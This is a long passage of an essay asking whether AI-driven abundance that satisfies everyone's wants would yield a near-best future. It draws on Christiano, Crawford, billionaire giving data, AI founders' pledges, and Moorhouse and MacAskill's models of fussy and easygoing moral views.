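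The argument also depends on patient people wanting good things. Christiano thinks most of them do, because people judging the distant future tend to use their more public-spirited values, and few want a large part of civilisation's resources for themselves. He admits that he is drawing mostly on academics and intellectuals. Judged by his own values, he expects the result to be perhaps 10 times worse than a future that followed those values exactly, but probably not 1,000 times worse. This estimate supports the modest conclusion, but a future with a tenth of the attainable value is far from near-best.

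Christiano also suspects that altruists would create most of the value even with only 1 per cent of the resources. Selfish people might make a good world for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that those people are happy. They might fill the future with machines that experience nothing, or with minds that want to survive but feel no joy. This estimate depends on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

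Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes each step of the argument. His main objection is that patient people include religious and political fanatics. He models groups whose share of the population grows when their values spread faster than average. In one version, people with values like Christiano's start as 1 per cent of the population, and their values spread 50 per cent faster than everyone else's. They reach about 10 per cent after five time steps and 60 per cent after ten, where a time step might be a year or a decade.

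Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2 per cent but spread 20 per cent faster than the altruists. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent and then falls as the fanatics take over. He doesn't think any fanatical group would keep that advantage permanently, but he finds it just as implausible that altruists would always outpace every fanatical group. Altruists may be better at cooperating and understanding the world, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents.

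He also doubts that patient people will have more influence than impatient ones. People who care about distant consequences have more reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible. A leader who cares only about the next few years may reshape institutions for a very long time without intending to.

Crawford's objection about fanatics seems right, since the mathematics of saving is the same for a patient altruist and a patient zealot. Christiano's claim that patient people are mostly kind therefore needs evidence about people, and he offers little. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that patient savers won't have time to get ahead if people settle the major decisions soon after AI arrives. Christiano granted in a reply to a reader that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this at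 more than 50 per cent, but not 90.

Patience could also leave people without help in the meantime. In the savings example, the patient group grows richer relative to others by spending very little, but people who lose their jobs in the first decades can't wait two centuries for the money.

### What rich people do now

If the formula were right for most people, today's billionaires should already be giving away nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion. A 5 per cent return on that would be $800 billion a year, and they estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of the return. Their estimate of giving is rough, because it starts from a figure of $190 billion given in 2022 by everyone worth more than $30 million and assumes that billionaires gave about a quarter of it, in line with their share of that group's wealth.

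They caution that billionaires probably reinvest most of their earnings, so giving may make up 20 to 50 per cent of their spending. If so, billionaires spend $50 billion to $200 billion a year on themselves, or 6 to 25 per cent of the assumed return, and save most of the rest.

These figures support half of the argument. Billionaires do seem to run out of things to buy for themselves, since even the higher figure is little more than 1 per cent of their wealth. But they save most of the surplus. Some may be altruists who will give it away later. Others may want to keep it because a large shareholding brings control and rank, or to leave it to their children.

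Billionaires differ widely in how much of their wealth they give away. MacKenzie Scott and Jeff Bezos, who divorced in 2019, both got their fortunes from Amazon. *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026) reports that, by *Forbes*' count in 2025, Scott had given away about 40 per cent of her wealth and Bezos about 1.7 per cent. Bezos's gifts of stock this year came to less than 0.2 per cent of his fortune of about $377 billion. *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) puts Soros's lifetime giving at 76 per cent. The formula can fit all three only if their values of *a* are very different, in which case how much they care explains their giving far better than how rich they are.

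Studies of ordinary incomes support the same conclusion. *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (Meer and Priday, 2021) used an American survey that followed 10,665 households every other year from 2000 to 2016. Richer households were more likely to give and gave larger amounts. But Econofact reports that giving as a percentage of income was roughly flat, averaging between 1.44 and 2.01 per cent across income groups. This percentage did rise with wealth, according to The NonProfit Times' *Generosity Across Income And Wealth*.

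The formula predicts something quite different, with no giving below a threshold and almost total giving far above it. A better fit for the flat pattern is

U = ln x + b·ln y,

in which the want to help others levels off just as selfish wants do. People then give the same share, *b*/(1 + *b*), at every income, and a *b* of 0.02 gives about 2 per cent. This could happen if people give partly to feel that they have done their bit.

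If output rose a hundredfold, even gifts of 2 per cent of it would average $28,000 for everybody on Earth. But the money might not reach everybody, because donors tend to choose causes close to home. The gifts Scott has announced for 2026 include money for Meals on Wheels America, a university in North Carolina and two education charities in Georgia.

Research on whether wealth makes people kinder is divided. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* (2023) summarises experiments in which upper-class people donated less or behaved less ethically, and others in which better-off people were more likely to return misdelivered letters. It suggests the results may differ because of national customs, the kind of behaviour studied and whether anybody is watching.

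The broadest evidence is more encouraging. *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* covers 76 countries and finds that richer people tend to be more helpful to others. In 69 of them, for example, people with higher incomes were more willing to return a favour. Returning favours is weak evidence for premise 7, though, because that premise is about people and animals who have no favours to offer. None of these studies can show how people would behave if they were a hundred times richer.

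### Pledges from the AI companies

The people most likely to own the wealth from AI have made unusually large promises to donate it. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company. In October, Sataua (2026) valued the pledge at nearly $80 billion in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, using the latest private share price. At the price set in the company's stock market launch in November, it was worth $112 billion.

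*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports, however, that the company's own filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They have no legal force, and the founders haven't decided on the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year.

Anthropic has separately put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a public benefit fund that can give to charities or pay money directly to particular groups of people. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value rises by half. If these rises compound and the board adds shares every time, a hundredfold rise in value would bring the fund to about 27 per cent of the company. This is a rare promise to give a larger *share* as wealth grows, which is what the formula predicts, but Anthropic has announced no timetable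 for paying anything out.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds a 26 per cent stake in it, worth about $130 billion. Together with the Anthropic founders' pledge and the public benefit fund, that makes about $316 billion, or $40 for each person on Earth. If the value of these holdings rose a hundredfold and the holders paid out 5 per cent a year, each person would get about $200 a year. These sums are enormous for charity, but they could not replace people's wages.

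These donors are not typical of the rich, either. Olson notes that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei complained that many wealthy people in technology had adopted a "cynical and nihilistic attitude" towards philanthropy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The man who dies rich dies disgraced*, reports, for example, that the investor Peter Thiel dismissed the Giving Pledge as a "fake boomer club". More than 250 of the world's richest people have signed that pledge, promising to give away at least half their fortunes.

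Donors can also redirect money they have promised. Warren Buffett, who had given $48 billion to the Gates Foundation, is now sending his money to foundations his family runs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*). Elon Musk said in October that he would give one of his SpaceX shares to every child in America, but by 1 December he had not yet transferred any.

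Money that donors have already given away may also take a long time to reach anybody. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that the median payout in 2024 among the 144 foundations with more than $1 billion was 5.1 per cent. Foundations' investments have returned about 7.2 per cent a year over the past five years. At those rates, an endowment doubles in about 33 years while the foundation gives away about the legal minimum. This is the kind of patience Christiano describes, except that the saving has no end date.

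### What else could absorb the surplus

A deeper weakness of the formula is that *y* could stand for anything whose value to the owner never levels off. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most resources would go to the wants that level off most slowly. Their examples include shrines to the owner's image and galaxy-scale works of art built to outdo a rival's.

Small differences in how much people value different uses of money would then have large effects. Suppose someone values each dollar spent on other people at one millionth and each dollar spent on monuments at 10 per cent more. They would keep about $909,000 for themselves, spend the rest on monuments and give other people nothing, although they value spending on others almost as much.

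How people behave now may also be a poor guide to what they would do with much more. Consider someone whose benefit is

U = ln x + ln y + c·z,

where *z* is spending on monuments and *c* is one ten-millionth per dollar. With $1 million, this person splits the money equally between themselves and others and builds nothing, because the first dollar on a monument is worth far less than another dollar on either of the others. With $1 billion, they keep $10 million, give $10 million away and spend $980 million on monuments. Friends who knew them as a millionaire would have called them remarkably generous, and would have been right, but their giving falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent of what they have.

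Ideological spending is harder to classify, because donors usually believe their cause helps others. Musk spent at least $474 million backing Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, compared with the $629 million in stock that Bezos gave to nonprofits this year. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Political opponents of Musk or Anthropic could think the money did harm. A donor with a trillion dollars and a mistaken view of what is good could do far more harm than one who spent the money only on luxuries for themselves.

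Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would listen if AI advisers tried to correct such mistakes by telling them what would do the most good. They imagine buying a birthday present for your partner while suspecting that, after countless years of moral reflection, you would spend the money differently. Few people would change the present. Many donors may feel the same way about giving to their church, their old university or their country.

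Rivalry among the rich can sometimes benefit other people. *Forbes* ranks America's most generous philanthropists, and a billionaire who wants to top that list has to give money away. But the benefit depends on what the rich admire, and a generation that admired private fleets of spacecraft would compete to own the largest one.

Altruists may be more common among people with unlimited wants than in the population as a whole. Few people today have ambitions on the scale of galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common in this group. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would then make up about a tenth of the people competing for the surplus. They might get more than a tenth of what they want by bargaining with the others, but the others would still spend most of the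 surplus on something else.

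## Comparing a world of satisfied people with the best attainable future

Suppose every premise holds, so that AI makes the world a hundred times richer, people stay in charge of it, the owners share enough, and nearly everyone alive gets nearly everything they want for themselves. That future would be good compared with today. To find out whether it would also be near-best, we have to compare it with the other futures people could have had.

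### What the fractions mean

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill rate futures on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for a best feasible future. They define a best feasible future as one good enough that a very well-informed observer would give people a one in 10,000 chance of doing as well or better.

Every other future is valued by comparing it with gambles between the two ends of the scale. If a coin toss between the ends is better than getting a particular future for certain, that future is worth less than half as much as the best, so it isn't mostly-great. Equal increases are worth the same anywhere on the scale, so going from 10 to 20 per cent of the best is worth as much as going from 45 to 55.

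Most people's horror of extinction includes horror at their own family dying, which could distort the comparison. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this by placing the extinction a few hundred years from now. A reader pointed out that a violent end and a gentle one after a million pleasant years can't both be worth exactly 0. MacAskill agreed that they should have defined the extinction scenario more narrowly.

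The method also requires a moral view that can consistently rank any two gambles. Someone who thinks a world of monks and a world of artists can't be compared has no way to place some futures on the scale. For that person, there may be no answer to how close universal satisfaction comes to the best attainable future.

### Common-sense utopia

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are free, happy and at peace. They also have many cultures to choose from, science advances without endangering anyone, and Earth is a natural paradise again. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

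Common-sense utopia is a generous stand-in for a world of satisfied people, because satisfying everyone doesn't guarantee peace or good treatment of animals and nature. If common-sense utopia falls well short of the best attainable future, a world that only satisfied its people probably would too.

Most people would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse share this intuition but think it is mistaken.

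One reason to doubt that common-sense utopia is close to the best attainable future is that people picture an ideal world by removing the troubles they know. Medieval Europeans told stories of Cockaigne, a land where everybody stayed young and had as much food and sex as they liked. In his launch post for the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill remarks that medieval peasants would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, though people who live in them can see how much is wrong. The people of common-sense utopia might likewise find our idea of perfection rather modest.

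The comparison with Cockaigne could also mislead by suggesting that people will notice whatever is still missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that for most of history people lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often not even the victims could see that these were wrong. These practices came from people's moral beliefs, not from a shortage of resources, so wealth alone would not have ended them. An optimist can reply that abundance would cure today's worst failings, such as extreme poverty. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is possible, just as a single new drug could give an excellent life to someone whose only serious problem is chronic pain. Their case therefore depends on flaws that would remain when everybody was rich and content.

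### Flaws that contented people might miss

On the *total view* in population ethics, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, a world of a hundred billion satisfied people could have far too few people. If the American fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman, the United States would now have more than a billion people. The total view counts the absence of the additional people as an enormous loss, but hardly anyone feels it, because people who were never born can't complain and the living don't miss them.

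But some rivals to the total view rank futures in the opposite order. Suppose one world has a hundred billion people who each have a wellbeing of 100, and another has a hundred trillion who each have a wellbeing of 1. The totals are 10 trillion and 100 trillion, so on the total view the crowded world is ten times better. A *critical-level view* subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. With a threshold of 5, the smaller world scores 9.5 trillion and the crowded one scores minus 400 trillion, which is far worse than extinction. A society that chose the wrong theory could therefore lose nearly everything of value even if its members were glad to be alive.

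Rival accounts of a good life give nearly the same advice today, but a civilisation able to design minds would have to choose between them. It might fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friends, projects or understanding. If wellbeing consists of goods like friendship and knowledge, nearly everything valuable would be lost. If instead only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation of scholars, lovers and mountaineers would be using resources that could have produced far more happiness. Either society might be entirely satisfied and still have chosen the wrong account.

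*Badly divided space.* Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of settlement to claim nearly all the resources people will ever reach, because whoever arrives first may be able to hold a solar system permanently. If the rule is first come, first served, a few owners could end up with almost everything. If everyone alive at the time gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, much of it will go to people who have no use for a distant star. Some environmentalists would think it a catastrophe to settle other stars at all, while other people would think it a catastrophe to leave them empty. People around the Sun could live happily in any of these cases.

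*Caring too little about later generations.* Suppose that in 2100 people give each year 2 per cent less weight than the year before. They would accept a benefit next year in exchange for losing half as much in every year from 2300 onwards, because the weighted losses add up to only 44 per cent of the benefit. If civilisation lasted a million years, the unweighted loss would be nearly 500,000 times the benefit.

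The definition of common-sense utopia rules out widespread suffering among animals and digital minds, but its citizens could still own digital minds and give them much poorer lives than those minds might have had.

Each of these is a flaw only on some moral views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't try to settle which views are right. The list should worry anyone who is unsure, since on most of these questions no choice is safe on every reasonable view. Someone who has considered the total view and rejected it has much less reason to worry. If they think it is no loss at all when happy people are never born, they can ignore the first item, and the case then depends on the others.

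### Linear views and unused galaxies

The gap between a satisfied world and the best attainable one is widest on *linear views*, which hold that value grows in proportion to the resources used well. On these views, a billionth planet adds as much value as the first if its people are equally happy. The total view is usually linear at large scales.

People could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just a 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Common-sense utopia would use much less than a galaxy. Even if each of its hundred billion people had the million watts in Shulman's energy budget, they would need only about one four-billionth of the Sun's output, and the Sun is one of roughly 10²² stars within reach.

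Linear views therefore rank some alarming gambles highly. On such a view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be at least 180,000 times as good as the certainty of an ideal society filling the Milky Way. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that linear views can seem fanatical, and many people will see this ranking as a reason to look for another view. The same worry about the total view led MacAskill to develop a new theory with Christian Tarsney, which he introduces in Forethought's *The Saturation View*. Others prefer bounded views, on which value has an upper limit.

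Reaching every galaxy would not be enough on a linear view either, because people also have to use the resources well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of different uses is probably *fat-tailed*, meaning that the best uses produce far more value than almost all the others, much as a few cities and fortunes are far larger than the rest.

Suppose the best use of a star's energy is worth 100 times a typical happy use. A civilisation that controlled every galaxy but devoted 90 per cent of its resources to typical uses and 10 per cent to the best would achieve about 11 per cent of the attainable value. To achieve half, it would have to devote nearly half its resources to the best use. But if the best use were only twice as good as a typical one, typical uses alone would achieve half the attainable value, and any reasonably happy civilisation of that size would be mostly-great.

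The thickness of the tail therefore matters a great deal, but there is little evidence about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to health programmes, which differ hugely in how much good they do per dollar. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who described a few seconds of bliss during his epilepsy as worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either would really have made the trade. In a survey they cite, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

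This is evidence that human experiences vary a great deal, but it is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, which would have to account for the largest differences. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty is enough to make the expected difference large. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the best use is twice as good as a typical one and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1,000 times as good, the best use is on average about 100 times as good. The average is correct, but on the same numbers a typical use would still have a 90 per cent chance of getting half the attainable value.

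### The value of the future as a product

Linear views require enormous scale, which many people will reject. Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on scale. They suggest that the goodness of a society may depend on several things multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that doing very badly on one of them makes the whole product small. A world of happy, free people who were all copies of one another could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a highly diverse world of happy people who weren't free.

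In one illustration, a society scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

To see how often futures go well on this model, Moorhouse and MacAskill give each factor an independent random score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, and the one at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat as the best feasible future in this example, is worth 0.48.

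A mostly-great future must reach half of that, 0.24, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures do. A near-best future must reach 0.43, and fewer than one in 500 do. The table shows how much these results depend on the number of factors.

| Number of factors | Average value | 99.9th percentile | Average as a share of the 99.9th percentile | Futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 50% | 50% |
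| 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 26% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.4% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, a stricter standard than the example uses. With five factors, that future is worth 0.64, and only 0.6 per cent of futures are mostly-great. One reader of the forum summary asked whether anything important happens in the last 0.01 per cent of futures. In this model it does, because value there can rise from 0.64 to a maximum of 1.

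### Testing the model

Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a toy model, and several of its assumptions push the result downwards.

The assumption that the five factors are independent is the easiest to doubt, because a society wise enough to get one difficult question right will probably do better on the others. If all five factors always had the same score, each would still average 0.5, but the average value of the future would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, and 13 per cent of futures would be mostly-great. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill notes that linking the factors can greatly improve the expected future without improving any single factor.

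Awkwardly, this implies that one person who decided everything might do better than many people who each decided one thing. Even if that person's score never rose above 0.8, the average value would be 0.055, nearly twice what the independent deciders achieve. MacAskill doesn't conclude that people should seek such power. He warns that anyone who gets it may behave less nobly than they expect, and that people who try to increase their own share of influence will meet resistance from everyone else.

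Abundance could strengthen or weaken the links between the factors. Wealth, education and good AI advice might improve every factor at once, which would make the future much better than the model predicts. But abundance also lets people act more independently, and when different people decide different matters, one can get something important wrong even if the rest get everything right.

The even spread of scores from 0 to 1 is also only an assumption. An optimist could say that abundance makes very low scores unlikely. If each of the five factors averaged 0.9, the future would be worth 0.59 on average, and the average future would be mostly-great. The factors would need to average about 0.87 for the future to be worth half of a perfect score. So the optimist has to believe that rich, free people will do very well on every factor, since scores of 0.7 on all five give only 0.17.

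Multiplication fits some mistakes better than others. If a whole civilisation fills its worlds with beings that feel nothing, success elsewhere can't make up for it. But if one world in a hundred mistreats its inhabitants and the other ninety-nine flourish, it seems more natural to add up the worlds' value, in which case the mistake reduces the total by a few per cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person's life, in which severe depression or chronic pain can undo much of the good in everything else. The comparison is fair for flaws that run through a whole society but poor for flaws confined to a small part of it.

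The model assumes that no score can fall below 0, which raises the result by excluding futures worse than extinction. If one factor, the quality of digital minds' lives, ran from −1 to 1 instead, the average value of the future would be exactly 0, and half of all futures would be worse than extinction. Higher scores on the other four factors would make those futures worse. For example, more resources would mean more suffering.

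MacAskill guesses that a unit of suffering should count for four to ten times as much as a unit of happiness. On that view, a future would be no better than extinction if 9 to 20 per cent of its minds, depending on the weight, suffered as intensely as the others flourished. Replying to a reader who worried about wild animals, he said they would hardly affect the total, because digital minds could outnumber them more than a billion to one in our solar system alone. Whether the future is better than extinction could therefore depend on how people treat digital minds.

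Shulman raised a different objection in a comment on the forum summary. He argued that if the future were so fragile, people who fixed one problem would still get many others wrong, so the future would remain an extreme failure. He thinks it is more useful to focus on the possibility that better knowledge, better bargaining and greater wealth lead people to get things right systematically. In that case, the main task is to prevent a disaster that would stop them, such as a permanent and erratic dictatorship.

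MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. With 100 independent factors, perfecting one would leave the average future at about 10⁻³⁰. With five, perfecting one would double the average to 0.06, and perfecting four would raise it to 0.5. Shulman's objection is therefore more about where people should put their effort than about whether a satisfied world is close to the best. On that question, he hopes instead that wealth helps people find the right answers, but the evidence that richer societies become more tolerant is too weak to give that hope much support.

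### How good a future to expect

In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. After working through the arguments with Moorhouse, he raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent, and after more analysis he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. The five-factor model gives 6.5 per cent, but this doesn't confirm his estimate, since neither number rests on data.

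The estimate is an average over all futures in which humanity survives, including those in which people work out what is best and deliberately pursue it. It therefore doesn't directly measure how good a world of satisfied people would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare deliberately pursuing the best outcome to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at making them. If everybody got what they wanted for themselves, nobody would be aiming at the best outcome, so on Moorhouse and MacAskill's view such a world should usually do worse than the average.

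Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) also points out that a middling estimate might combine some confidence that a great future is almost impossible with some confidence that it is very easy to reach. Someone who gives easygoing liberalism a 7 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise expects a satisfied world to be worth almost nothing on this scale, ends up with about the same estimate as someone who is sure that the future will be worth 7 per cent of the best. Only the first person thinks that the argument from abundance could succeed completely.

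Moorhouse warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be bleak. He thinks that even at a hundred-thousandth of the best, it could be wildly better than today, and all its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. Suppose the best feasible future contained ten billion billion happy lives. A hundred-thousandth of that would be a hundred trillion happy lives, about a thousand times the number of people ever born.

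Anyone choosing between common-sense utopia and the world as it is should choose the utopia, whatever percentage of the best attainable future's value it achieves. That percentage matters when people decide whether to work on making a good future better, but whether such work can make a difference matters just as much. MacAskill thinks the case for the work is weakest on the second point. He says that if his argument fails, it will be because nobody can find a practical way to improve the distant future, and he compares the problem to AI safety, which looked just as hopeless a decade ago.

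## Moral views on which satisfying everyone is nearly the best outcome

MacAskill's estimate that the average future would be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible one depends on moral assumptions that many people would reject. He and Moorhouse call a moral view *fussy* if, on that view, people who don't deliberately aim at the best have less than roughly a 1 per cent chance of reaching a mostly-great future. The higher that chance, the more *easygoing* the view.

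An optimist can build an easygoing view from three ideas that have serious defenders: lives go well when people get what they want, never being born harms nobody, and beyond some point, more good things make the world only slightly better. Someone who believed all three could reasonably doubt that common-sense utopia was missing anything important. An optimist can also refuse to judge the world as a whole, and say that "good" only means what they and the people close to them want.

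### Getting what one wants

On a *preference account of wellbeing*, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. If a composer would rather finish a difficult symphony than spend a more pleasant year by the sea, then finishing it is better for them, despite the lost pleasure. This account fits the argument from abundance well, because satisfying everyone's preferences would give nearly everyone nearly the best life open to them.

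The philosopher Derek Parfit tested the account with several examples in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one, he meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly hopes the stranger will be cured. Long after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. Parfit's wish has come true, but his life is no better for it. An optimist can accept this, since the argument from abundance covers only what people want for themselves.

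Parfit also imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. You wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and you always have one available. Your life contains many more satisfied desires, but hardly anyone would call it better. Parfit's solution is to count only what people want for their lives as a whole, and few people would want a life of addiction.

That remedy fails for a man whose great ambition is to spend his whole life counting blades of grass, an example Parfit took from John Rawls. Some philosophers reply that unreasonable wants should be excluded. But someone then has to judge which wants are reasonable, and getting what one wants is no longer enough for a good life.

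Shulman and Bostrom extend the problem to minds that engineers might design. A digital mind could want only that somebody presses a particular red button at least once, or that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true. We could require that the mind also endorses its wants, or feels joy when they come true, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could probably build that in too. Engineers could even give the mind ordinary human wants, such as for love and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

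Suppose a mind that wants only fourteen stars runs on a thousandth of a watt. The million watts that Shulman's energy budget allots to one person could then run a billion of these minds, all perfectly satisfied. If every satisfied mind makes the world better, a hundred billion satisfied humans would achieve a trivial fraction of the best feasible value. If extra satisfied minds add nothing, the optimist's argument relies on a claim about population and no longer on the preference account. The optimist could also deny that such minds have good lives, but would then have to say what these minds lack and show that satisfied people would have it.

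Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could also engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. An optimist can exclude such cases by counting only the wants people have before anyone alters them, but every generation shapes the wants of the next, and there is no obvious line between raising a child to be content and engineering one to be content.

### Making people happy, not making happy people

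The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On *person-affecting* views like his, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Empty galaxies are no loss on such views, because the people who might have lived there don't exist and nobody is worse off. So a world that satisfies everyone who does exist has little left to improve.

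But suppose a government has to choose between a clean energy policy and a dirty one that will damage the climate in 200 years. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after 200 years hardly anyone alive under one policy would have been born under the other. If people's lives under the dirty policy are still worth living, almost none of them can say that the clean policy would have been better for them.

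Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. If protecting them requires any sacrifice from people alive today, the view may even give us a reason not to. They expect most people to reject the strict view because of this. By the same reasoning, the present generation could permissibly use up everything within its reach, as long as its descendants' lives were just worth living.

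The strict view also undermines the scale from extinction to the best feasible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine extinction a few hundred years from now. If only people alive today matter, and they have all died by then, extinction is no worse than the best feasible future, so no outcome can be placed a fraction of the way between them. If today's people could live for millions of years, extinction would be worse again, but satisfying them fully might take enormous resources.

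A weaker version counts everyone but gives existing people extra weight. Suppose one existing person counts as much as a million possible people, and the best feasible future contains ten billion billion happy lives. Today's 8 billion people would carry less than 0.1 per cent of the total weight. Satisfying existing people is therefore nearly the best outcome only if the preference for them is almost absolute.

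Other philosophers agree with Narveson that creating happy people is neutral, but think that creating miserable people is bad. On this *asymmetric* view, preventing miserable digital minds could justify large sacrifices by existing people. Some argue that the view even favours extinction, because some future people will certainly have miserable lives and, on this view, the happy ones cannot make up for them. Others dispute that inference. An optimist who takes the asymmetric view has to argue both that people now alive will be satisfied and that hardly anyone in the future will have a life not worth living.

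### A limit on the value of the universe

On a *bounded view*, value has an upper limit, and common-sense utopia may already be so close to it that another billion galaxies would add little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, however, that most bounded views are also fussy.

The most natural limit applies to the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Suppose value can't exceed 100, and each flourishing civilisation closes one-trillionth of the remaining gap. If a trillion other civilisations flourish, the universe is already at about 63. Humanity would close a trillionth of the remaining 37 by doing as well as it possibly can, and half a trillionth by doing half as well. Its contribution is so small that the value it adds is almost exactly proportional to how well it does, so a civilisation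 that uses a billionth of its resources well adds only about a billionth of what it could have added.

This argument depends on other civilisations existing. If humanity were alone, the value of the universe would depend almost entirely on what people did, and it could be easy for them to bring that value close to an upper limit.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

An optimist can instead apply the limit to the *difference* humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, and on this view we care about what happens inside our own bubble, however many others there are. The limit still has to be low, because humanity could never get near a very high one.

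This version can rank options strangely. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One policy always adds 10, so the total will be 10 or 20. Another adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 and nothing if it is worth 10, so the total will be 21 or 10. The second policy is at least as good by any measure of how the universe turns out. But someone who cares about the difference humanity makes, and gives diminishing weight to larger differences, could easily choose the first, because the second has a 50 per cent chance of making no difference.

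These views also differ in how they combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. One can apply the limit to the goods and the bads *separately* and then add the results, or count them *jointly*, by subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the limit to what remains.

For the table, suppose that humanity's contribution has a limit of 1 and that each star system full of flourishing closes four-fifths of the remaining gap, so common-sense utopia scores 0.8. Suffering lowers the score in the same way, toward a limit of −1. A "bad" star system contains as much suffering as a good one contains flourishing.

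| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10²² star systems, one of them bad | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10²² star systems, a tenth of them bad | 0 | 1.00 |
| A million good galaxies and a million bad ones | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus one common-sense utopia | 0 | 0.80 |

Under separate counting, a single bad star system among the 10²² within reach would ruin the future. The goods are already at their limit, so the other star systems can't compensate for it. For scale, the same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth is four millionths of a cent. Many people also think that suffering has no lower limit, or a much lower one, in which case an even smaller amount would ruin the future.

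Separate counting penalises a civilisation much less if it stays small. If a thousandth of common-sense utopia were bad, its score would fall by only about 0.002. An optimist could count separately and still call a small utopia mostly-great, provided people never spread suffering across the galaxy. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think people will probably settle other stars, and if people there mostly do as they like, it is hard to see who would prevent every cruelty.

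Joint counting is easygoing because humanity would reach almost the full value even with suffering in a tenth of all star systems. But as the last two rows of the table show, a future with equal amounts of flourishing and suffering is no better than extinction on this view, and adding one happy solar system makes it mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this *scale tipping* and find it hard to believe that such a tiny change could matter so much.

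Joint counting can also make extinction look attractive. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, which is possible if value has no lower limit. A one in 10,000 chance of the worst would then cancel a near-certainty of the best. Setting a lower limit avoids this, but if the world were already close to that limit, someone with this view could accept a coin toss between enough good to make up for the existing suffering and any amount of further suffering.

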